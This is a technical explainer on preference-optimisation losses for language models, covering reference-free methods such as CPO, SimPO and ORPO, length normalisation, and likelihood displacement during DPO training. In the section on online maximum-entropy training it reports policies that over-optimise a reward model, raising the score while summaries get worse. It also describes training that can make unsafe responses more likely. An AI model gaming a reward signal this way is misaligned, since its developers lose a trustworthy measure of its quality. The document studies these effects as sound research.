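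$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,U) = \log N - H(\pi).$$

The objective therefore becomes reward plus $\beta$ times entropy. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an established method in robotics and control. Its best policy is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

Liu and colleagues complete the DPO derivation from this starting point and get exactly the contrastive term. They also prove that every family of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains a member of the form $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the counterpart of Rafailov and colleagues' result about rewards. The contrastive term is therefore the exact counterpart of DPO for a different objective, and doesn't need a bound to justify it as an approximation to DPO.

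*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that with no KL penalty at all, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. With a uniform reference, the entropy term still prevents this collapse, but the objective no longer ties the policy to its starting point.

Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution can greatly increase the reward a good response needs to become likely. Suppose one 20-token response is good and the other $10^{94}$ or so are nonsense with a reward of zero. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, the good response needs a reward of 21.6 to get half the probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would have to prefer it to any given nonsense response by odds of more than two billion to one. If a reference model gives the good response a probability of 1%, a reward of 0.46 is enough.

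Preference datasets contain few comparisons with nonsense, so they can't supply the extremely low rewards needed to rule it out under a uniform reference model. If training moves the policy only slightly from an SFT checkpoint, the policy may never need those rewards, because the checkpoint already gives nonsense very little probability. In that case, the checkpoint and the short training run keep the policy from producing nonsense, rather than the objective.

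### Training the same objective online

Some consequences of removing the reference model don't show up when training on a fixed dataset, because the policy generates nothing during training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the entropy objective online, with the policy generating new responses and a reward model scoring them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against human-written ones. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with the ordinary KL penalty.

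They divided the entropy bonus by the length of the response, because a policy can otherwise increase the bonus by writing longer responses. Many runs still over-optimised, meaning that the reward model's score kept rising while the summaries stopped improving or got worse.

| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Over-optimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$, and better than SFT |
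| 2.8 billion | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$, and never better than SFT |
| 6.9 billion | Over-optimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ |

With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at which all three entropy runs failed. The smallest model trained stably with the entropy bonus, but setting the bonus to zero gave similar results, so this run isn't evidence that the bonus helps. The low learning rate probably kept it stable.

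Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when the policy drifts. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls it back. An entropy bonus grows when the policy produces text to which it assigns low probability, so drifting can increase the reward. Even very tight limits on the size of each update did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus, so it penalised variety. The smallest model then trained well at $10^{-6}$, but no setting they tried gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement.

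They ran each configuration once, on one task, so the middle-sized model's poor results may be partly chance. CPO trains on a fixed dataset and includes a behaviour-cloning term, whereas these runs did neither. The results suggest caution about using the contrastive term's underlying objective online, but they are weaker evidence about CPO as Xu and colleagues used it.

Çağatan and Akgün accept that reference-free training can work well offline, and they suggest a reason. In DPO, the reference model shifts each pair's margin. They tracked that shift while training the smallest Pythia model and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a fixed number might do the same job. But they plotted averages over batches, which hide how much the shift varies between pairs, and a fixed number would discard that variation.

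### Experiments with and without a reference model

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct offline comparison. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO and, separately, with CPO's contrastive term but not its behaviour-cloning term. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own answers. The score is the model's win rate, corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

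| Training objective | Best $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2 score | Pairs the policy ranks correctly | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| Contrastive term alone | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744 |
| Prompt-free reference | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

With the contrastive term, the policy ranked more pairs correctly, which is what Yuan and colleagues want from a loss, but its answers were worse than DPO's and twice as long. Lowering $\beta$ in DPO from 0.01 to 0.005 had a similar effect, raising the share of correctly ranked pairs to 70.4% but cutting the AlpacaEval score to 12.36. How well a policy ranks existing responses is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the responses it generates.

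The best $\beta$ for the contrastive term was 100, which is 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model needed the extra entropy to avoid degenerating. Alternatively, a large $\beta$ may have worked because it limited how far each pair could push the policy. At $\beta = 100$, a log-probability gap of only 0.05 in the right direction gives a margin of 5 and a weight below 1%, so training almost stops for a pair as soon as its order is right.

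In the last row, the reference is the frozen SFT model's probability for the response without its prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes both alternatives to DPO as reference-free, but this one still needs a frozen model. This alternative produced outputs close to DPO's in length but scored lower, so having some reference helped with length, and conditioning it on the prompt probably helped with quality.

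The same experiments show that a better reference can improve DPO further. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, it fell to 15.37. For a second model, Tulu 2, Llama 3 helped slightly and the Mistral reference hurt. Both successful references were related to the model being trained, which suggests that a reference has to be similar to the policy as well as good. The results cover only small models on one benchmark with an automated judge, but a uniform distribution rules out this kind of improvement.

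Yuan and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of both approaches in HyPO, which uses the DPO margin with $a$ replaced by $\max(a, 0)$. HyPO keeps the reference model where the reference agrees with the label and ignores it elsewhere. The repaired bound holds under the same condition. On the running pair, HyPO's loss equals CPO's contrastive loss. The table gives both methods' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with CPO in its full form.

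| Starting model | DPO | CPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base with SFT | 22.6 | 13.1 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base with SFT | 24.3 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

CPO does worse than DPO in every row, but SimPO, which also has no reference model, does better than DPO. A badly chosen $\beta$ probably doesn't explain why DPO does worse than SimPO, since Yuan and colleagues' search included 0.01, the value that worked best for Liu and colleagues' Mistral model. So the result depends heavily on the rest of the loss, not just on whether there is a reference model. SimPO averages over tokens, which deals with the length problem that CPO's contrastive term doesn't address.

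Only part of HyPO's gain over DPO comes from its central idea, replacing $a$ with $\max(a,0)$. The full method also adds a fixed amount to the required margin and uses a model already trained with SimPO as its reference, so it depends on an earlier reference-free run. On the two Llama models, the replacement alone accounts for a little over half of the average gain. In a separate run with no other change, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time.

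Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback that applies equally to CPO. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, DPO reduces the weight on that pair sooner, while HyPO and CPO keep pushing the policy towards the worse response. A uniform distribution discards the reference model's useful information about label errors, so the case for dropping the reference model is strongest when the labels are more trustworthy than the starting model.

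## Length-normalised and odds-ratio objectives

Reference-free losses such as CPO and SimPO, which performed very differently in the HyPO experiments, vary in how they score a response, whether they set a target margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other, and whether they include an SFT term.

The choice of score mainly determines how length affects the comparison between responses. Let $S$ be the log-probability of a whole response and $A$ its average per token. In the running example, the dispreferred response has the higher total ($S_w=-20$, $S_l=-12$), but the preferred response has the higher average ($A_w=-1$, $A_l=-1.2$). Under the reference model both averages are −1.1, so the dispreferred response has a much higher total there only because it is shorter.

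The table gives each loss for one pair and its value on the running pair. The values use $\beta=0.1$ for CPO, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO and CPO-SimPO, and $\delta=1$ for SLiC-HF. They use $\lambda=0.1$ for ORPO and $\lambda=1$ elsewhere. In the ORPO row, $p=e^{A}$.

| Method | Contrastive term | Value | SFT term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | $\max(0,\;A_l-A_w)$ | 0 | $-S_w$ | 20 |
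| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\;\delta-S_w+S_l)$ | 9 | $-\lambda S_w$ | 20 |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta S_w-\beta S_l)$ | 1.171 | $-\lambda S_w$ | 20 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta A_w-\beta A_l-\gamma)$ | 0.744 | none | – |
| ORPO | $-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\big)$ | 0.055 | $-A_w$ | 1 |
| CPO-SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta A_w-\beta A_l-\gamma)$ | 0.744 | $-\lambda S_w$ | 20 |

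### RRHF and SLiC-HF

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which appeared shortly before DPO, pairs a ranking loss with an SFT term. It collects several responses to each prompt from the model itself, other models or people, and a reward model or human annotators rank them. Each response's score is its average log-probability under the policy. Whenever a lower-ranked response outscores a higher-ranked one, the loss adds the difference between their scores. The SFT term trains only on the highest-ranked response.

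RRHF's ranking loss is zero once a pair is in the right order, however small the margin. The pair in the running example is already in the right order by average log-probability per token, so RRHF only imitates the preferred response. Imitation dominates even when the order is wrong, because the ranking term uses average log-probabilities and the SFT term uses the total. For a 20-token response, the SFT term pushes the log-probability up 20 times as strongly as one comparison does. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking term by 10 and by 100, and the results got worse.

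"RRHF: Rank Responses to Align Language Models with Human Feedback without tears" argues that RRHF needs no KL penalty because it samples its responses before training, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing. But a fixed dataset doesn't stop the policy from drifting. The heavily weighted SFT term is a more likely reason RRHF trains stably.

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), also from 2023, scores responses by total log-probability and sets a target margin $\delta$. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, a pair adds nothing to the contrastive term once the preferred response leads by $\delta$. In the running example, the preferred response trails by 8, so with $\delta=1$ the term is 9, even though that response is more probable per token. CPO also uses total log-probability and an SFT term, but it has no target margin, and its logistic loss reduces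 a pair's weight gradually instead of setting it to zero at a threshold.

### SimPO's average score and target margin

SimPO combines RRHF's score with the logistic loss of DPO, adds a target margin $\gamma$, and has no SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(A_w-A_l)-\gamma\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_w$ and $A_l$ are the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The running pair's averages differ by 0.2, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $2\times0.2-0.5=-0.1$ and the loss is 0.744. The pair's weight in the gradient is 0.52, compared with 0.69 under CPO.

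Dividing by length also changes how the update is spread over tokens. DPO and CPO give every token the same weight, so a long response gets more total weight than a short one. SimPO gives each token in the 20-token response half the weight of a token in the 10-token response.

The target margin is a softer threshold than $\delta$ in SLiC-HF. When the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the dispreferred response's by $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.25 here, the pair's weight is one half, and it keeps shrinking as the lead grows. Meng and colleagues' best settings for four models correspond to leads between 0.12 and 0.8. At those leads, a typical token of the preferred response would be between 1.1 and 2.2 times as likely as one in the dispreferred response. This wide range gives a developer little guidance about where to start with a new model.

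Meng and colleagues justify scoring responses by average log-probability by arguing that training should match generation, which uses the policy alone. In a Mistral model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, they found that the preferred response had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly.

The finding doesn't establish that average log-probability is the right score. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and picks the best, often ranks them by this average. But chat models usually sample one token at a time, and the probability of sampling a whole response depends on the total log-probability. Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval 2 answers by sampling. They also found that raising $\gamma$ kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs after the quality of generated answers had begun to fall.

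Their ablations support the design better. For a Mistral base model after SFT, removing length normalisation cut the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. For an instruction-tuned Mistral, the rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, yet Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence from the SFT model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. When they later trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 at several learning rates, higher rates improved chat scores but made the model forget some of its mathematics and general knowledge. This suggests that a small learning rate partly replaces the reference model in limiting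 how far the policy moves.

### ORPO's odds ratio

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and found that the log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses rose as well. This happens because SFT teaches the model to write dialogue in general, which includes bad answers. They therefore add a mild penalty for dispreferred responses during SFT, so that the model learns the task and which answers to avoid in a single stage.

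The penalty uses odds. ORPO first turns the average log-probability into $p=e^{A}$, a typical probability per token, which is 0.368 for the preferred response and 0.301 for the dispreferred one. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, or 0.582 and 0.431. Their ratio is 1.350, and its logarithm is

$$\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)} = (A_w-A_l)+\log\frac{1-p_l}{1-p_w} = 0.200+0.100 = 0.300.$$

Applying $-\log\sigma$ gives 0.554, and multiplying by $\lambda=0.1$ gives 0.055. The SFT term is also an average, so long responses don't count for more in either part of the loss.

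Hong and colleagues explain odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate a response than not to, which is true for odds computed from the response's actual probability but not from $p$. Using odds instead of probabilities makes a difference in ORPO only because it normalises for length first. The running pair's actual probabilities, $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-12}$, are so small that the odds nearly equal the probabilities. The log odds ratio of the whole responses would therefore be almost exactly −8, which is CPO's gap.

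The gradient of the odds-ratio loss, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta A_w}{1-p_w}-\frac{\nabla_\theta A_l}{1-p_l}\right),$$

where OR is the odds ratio. The fraction in front is a weight like DPO's and equals 0.43 for the running pair. The divisors $1-p$ strengthen the push on a response as its tokens become more probable. (Hong and colleagues' text describes the amplification as greatest at low likelihood, which is the reverse of what their formula gives.)

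With $\lambda=0.1$, the ORPO paper's setting for Mistral 7B, the odds-ratio term adds only 7% to the SFT term's upward push on the preferred response. Its downward push on the dispreferred response is about as small, so ORPO is close to ordinary SFT with a slight correction.

Hong and colleagues use odds instead of a plain ratio of probabilities because, they argue, a probability ratio requires too extreme a contrast from a model that hasn't yet learned the task. Suppose $p_w=0.5$ and the loss requires a margin of 2.2. The log odds ratio reaches it when $p_l$ is 0.1. A log probability ratio multiplied by $\beta=0.2$, one of the values they consider, reaches it only when $p_l$ is below 0.00001. Pushing $p_l$ that low would severely suppress the dispreferred tokens, many of which also appear in good answers.

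The argument counts against small values of $\beta$, not against probability ratios in general. At SimPO's $\beta=2$ and without a target margin, $p_l=0.17$ would be enough, a milder requirement than ORPO's. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the preferred response is slightly more probable than the rejected one, the odds-ratio term is approximately SimPO's loss with no target margin and $\beta=1/(1-p_l)$. For the running pair, that $\beta$ is 1.43, and the approximation gives 0.286 instead of 0.300.

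### Combining CPO and SimPO

CPO-SimPO adds CPO's behaviour-cloning term to SimPO's loss. With $\lambda=1$, the running pair's loss is $0.744+20=20.744$. Only the contrastive term is length-normalised, so a long preferred response still has more influence through the behaviour-cloning term. The combined loss resembles RRHF's, but uses a logistic curve and a target margin instead of an abrupt cut-off.

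*Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (Wu, Arase and Nagata, 2025) uses a variant of CPO-SimPO to train models that rewrite text for language learners. It multiplies the dispreferred response's score by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how similar the two responses are, so a dispreferred response that is close to the preferred one is penalised less. When the factor is 1, the objective is the same as CPO-SimPO.

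With their settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1.5$, a pair's weight falls to one half only when the preferred response's average leads by 15, which would make its typical token more than three million times as likely as the rejected response's. No realistic policy reaches that lead, so every pair keeps a weight of about 0.8, even those the model has already learned. The small $\beta$ also weakens the contrastive push. Even when averaged over tokens, the behaviour-cloning term pushes the preferred response in the running example about 12 times as hard as the contrastive term does.

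A model trained this way should behave much like one trained by SFT on the preferred responses. Wu and colleagues found this to be true for single sentences, where the two scored about the same on one measure and preference training had a modest advantage on another. Preference training did better on whole documents.

### Length normalisation and length bias

Averaging does remove a bias in the scores. With totals, the preferred response in the running pair can match the dispreferred response's score only if its average rises from −1 to −0.6, while the dispreferred response's average stays at −1.2. A model trained on many such pairs learns to assign very high probability to the tokens of long responses. Meng and colleagues measured this effect as the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out responses. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59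 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value. DPO falls in between because its reference model cancels part of the effect of length.

Length normalisation doesn't necessarily make answers shorter. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were 13–26% longer than DPO's for three of four models and 3% shorter for the fourth. For the Mistral base model, they were twice as long as the SFT model's. Removing normalisation made that model's answers another 26% longer, but made the instruction-tuned Mistral's 6% shorter. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the model learns from the comparisons to write more, whichever score is used.

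The dataset also affects whether normalisation helps. Meng and colleagues added it to DPO, dividing each log-ratio by the response's length. The length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for the Mistral base model, whose preference data had a strong length bias. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, whose preferred and dispreferred responses were similar in length, the win rate fell from 26.8% to 21.7%.

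In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace SimPO's fixed $\gamma$ with a separate margin for each pair, which comes from a classifier trained to tell preferred responses from dispreferred ones. They trained four models with and without length normalisation and scored them on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length-corrected win rate, without → with normalisation | Raw win rate, without → with normalisation |
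|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.0 → 41.3 | 45.3 → 35.2 |
| The same, with preference labels from a better reward model | 48.3 → 52.3 | 51.2 → 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, base with SFT | 12.9 → 17.8 | 13.7 → 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 28.1 → 28.0 | 38.1 → 29.4 |

Normalisation improved scores that corrected for length or made little difference to them, but it lowered uncorrected scores by 7 to 10 points in three of the four rows. Jang and colleagues' examples show why. The model without normalisation writes longer, more detailed answers, which the GPT-4 judge tends to favour. Part of the case for normalisation therefore depends on seeing the extra length as padding, which is often reasonable, though a user who wants detail might disagree.

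### Tests of the separate components

Zhao and colleagues tested the components of these losses by adding them one at a time to DPO when training Llama 3 8B Instruct. They scored the answers on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Component | Added to | GPT-4, length-corrected | GPT-4, raw | Llama, length-corrected | Llama, raw |
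|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | DPO | +2.4 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| Target margin | DPO | −0.2 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| Target margin | Normalised DPO | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Mixed reference | DPO | −1.7 | −1.0 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Mixed reference | Normalised DPO | +3.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| SFT term | Normalised DPO | −4.4 | −3.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Length normalisation was the only component that helped on every measure, and it made the answers about 10% shorter. It barely improved the raw win rate under GPT-4, so most of the benefit again came from saying the same thing in fewer words. It was also the most important component of RainbowPO, which Zhao and colleagues assembled from the components that worked. Removing it lowered RainbowPO's length-corrected win rate from 51.7% to 45.7%.

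The target margin had no reliable effect on DPO, although SimPO performs worse without it. Zhao and colleagues explain this by interpreting $\gamma$ as a substitute for the reference model. DPO's reference model shifts each pair's margin by a different amount, whereas SimPO subtracts the same $\gamma$ from every pair, as if it had a reference model that always favoured the preferred response to the same degree. On this interpretation, a method that already has a reference model does not need $\gamma$.

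Based on this reading, RainbowPO subtracts a weighted average of $\gamma$ and the real reference model's amount. Adding this mixture to length normalisation raised the score by more than 3 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by almost nothing with Llama. Removing it from the finished RainbowPO method lowered the score by 1.1 points with one judge and raised it by 0.7 with the other. The reinterpretation of $\gamma$ is more convincing than the evidence for the mixture.

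A fixed $\gamma$ also has to be tuned, and Jang and colleagues found that SimPO's results varied sharply as they changed it. One SimPO run took 1.5 hours and one DPO run took 2, but they allowed for 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in SimPO and only three values of $\beta$ in DPO, so the full searches would take 27 hours and 6 hours. These totals depend on how many values a developer tries, but the extra runs can easily take more time than SimPO saves by dropping the reference model. IRPO avoids the search over $\gamma$ but has to train its classifier, so each run takes 3.7 hours. The length-normalised version of IRPO still had a lower length-corrected win rate than a well-tuned SimPO in three of the four rows above.

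The SFT term did worst when GPT-4 was the judge and made little or no difference when Llama was. Meng and colleagues found a larger effect when they added an SFT term to SimPO. The length-corrected win rate of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. Chat benchmarks alone are therefore a poor basis for leaving the term out.

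## Why training on comparisons can make the preferred response less likely

The contrastive losses of DPO, CPO and SimPO all fall when the margin between two responses grows, even if the preferred response becomes less probable. In the running example, the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred one −12. Suppose training moves these to −30 and −40. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.554 to 0.116 and CPO's contrastive loss from 1.171 to 0.313, but the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities would leave both losses unchanged.

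Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over a training run, even as the loss goes down. If the margin grows while the preferred response becomes less likely, the dispreferred response must become less likely too, so the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

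The task affects whether displacement is more likely to be benign or harmful. Many chat prompts have a wide range of good answers, and Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on them that displacement there is often benign. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is harmful. They suggest that this is why earlier work reported that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

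### A model with one parameter

A very small model shows how a response outside the pair can gain probability. It has three possible responses, No, Never and Yes, and one trainable number, $h$. The responses have logits of $-h$, $-2h$ and $h$ respectively. The model converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials.

Suppose the dataset contains one pair, in which "No" is preferred to "Never", and the model gives them log-probabilities of $-h$ and $-2h$. The difference is $-h-(-2h)=h$, so a contrastive loss pushes $h$ up, which makes both responses less likely.

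| | $h=0$ | $h=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of No | 0.333 | 0.114 |
| Probability of Never | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| Probability of Yes | 0.333 | 0.844 |
| Margin, with $\beta=1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |

At $h=1$ the model ranks the pair correctly, with No 2.7 times as likely as Never, but 84% of the time it answers Yes, which appears nowhere in the data. Yes becomes more likely because the only change that separates No from Never also moves both away from Yes. With more training, the probability of No falls further, to about 0.2% at $h=3$.

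A real model has billions of parameters, so training could in principle raise the probability of "No" and lower that of "Never" separately. Whether it does depends on how much the two responses rely on the same weights.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a test for this. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Each gradient is the direction in which a change of weights raises that response fastest. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, which changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

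$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

Here $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the same change to the model's weights makes both responses more likely. Subtracting one expression from the other gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks. Whether each response becomes more or less likely depends on the size of the inner product.

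| Inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between $\|g_w\|^2$ and a larger $\|g_l\|^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Between $\|g_l\|^2$ and a larger $\|g_w\|^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

In the one-parameter model at $h=0$, the gradients are $-1/3$ for No and $-4/3$ for Never. Their product, 4/9, lies between their squares, 1/9 and 16/9, so both responses become less likely.

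Yuan and colleagues call the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient. They observed that the dispreferred response often has the larger gradient, which is the condition for both responses to become less likely. Both can also become more likely, which is dangerous when the training is meant to suppress an unsafe response.

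Shared wording is one source of large inner products. Two answers might differ only in the word "positive" or "negative" and then continue identically. Training raises the probability of the preferred word. But the tokens after it are the same in both answers and appear in nearly the same context, so lowering their probability in the dispreferred answer also tends to lower it in the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the shared tokens are at least as likely after the preferred word as after the other. A longer shared ending lowers the preferred answer's probability more.

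The prediction was tested by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were single words. When both answers ended with the word "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Shared endings cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one-token responses. Their prompts ask whether the model would say a given statement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, a talk about the study, Razin (2025) gives the example "important goals sometimes require doing bad things". After a short round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They did ten runs per token pair, each with a different prompt, and kept only the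 runs in which the loss fell at every step.

| Model | Training pair | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable gains, similar meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of No | Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes | – |
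| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Tokens with a different meaning from the preferred token gained probability only when the two responses in the pair were similar. Variants of the preferred token differ from it in capitalisation or a leading space, so they are separate entries in the vocabulary.

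These figures give the largest fall between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish, and the step-by-step results are milder. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes had risen by 40 percentage points on average after five steps. By step 25, Yes was no longer among the top gainers, and "no" and "No" with a leading space had most of the probability. At step 100, no token with an opposite meaning was among the top gainers for any of the six pairs. When Llama was trained on the pair Sure and Yes, the preferred token finished 86 percentage points above its starting probability.

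The harmful shifts were therefore temporary. This is only partly reassuring, because they appeared in the first few steps, and ordinary training takes a few steps on each prompt rather than 100.

The same tests weaken several other explanations. Displacement occurred with a single training example, so it doesn't require conflicts between examples. It occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters, which has ample capacity to learn one token. It also occurred without the initial SFT and with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss.

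### The geometry of similar responses

Razin and colleagues explain these results through the last step of a language model's calculation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $\mathbf{W}_z$, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of $\mathbf{W}_z$ and $\mathbf{h}$. The one-parameter model has this form, with $h$ as the hidden embedding and −1, −2 and 1 as the unembeddings of No, Never and Yes.

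To make the mathematics manageable, they treat the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly, and they analyse very small steps. For a pair of single tokens, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

$$\langle \mathbf{W}_{y_w},\mathbf{W}_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\;\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}\rangle.$$

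The first part is large when the two tokens have similar vectors, and the rest is large when other likely tokens have vectors in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}$. At $h=0$ in the one-parameter model, the two parts are 2 and 1/3. Their sum exceeds the opposing upward push of 2, so the probability of No falls.

The direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}$ also determines which tokens gain most. When two tokens are similar, subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share, and what remains may have little to do with the preferred token. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along No's vector has length 0.16, while the part at right angles to it has length 3.14. Training then moves the hidden embedding mostly in a direction unrelated to No, and tokens whose vectors point in that direction gain. These lengths don't predict how much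 probability the preferred token will lose, though. In OLMo-1B the two lengths were much closer, at 1.62 and 2.26, but No lost far more probability than in Gemma-2B.

The preferred response can become less likely only if the hidden embedding changes. Razin and colleagues prove that with one prompt, one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the preferred token can never become less likely. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a single step, also with the hidden embedding fixed. The effect therefore doesn't appear in analyses that train only the last layer.

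When training uses many prompts, pairs from other prompts can further lower the probability of a prompt's preferred token. This can happen when another prompt's pair rejects the same token. It can also happen when the other pair contains two unrelated tokens, if the model, given the original prompt, already assigns that pair's preferred token a higher probability than its rejected one.

### Finding the pairs responsible

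For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position also matter. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $\mathbf{s}_w$ and $\mathbf{s}_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and dispreferred responses, then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle \mathbf{s}_w,\mathbf{s}_l\rangle-\|\mathbf{s}_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The exact formula multiplies each pair of positions by its own coefficient, while the score sets every coefficient to 1. This is a rough simplification, since on average only a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive.

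To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and took five groups of 512, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, while those in low-scoring groups gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, failed to identify the harmful pairs. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

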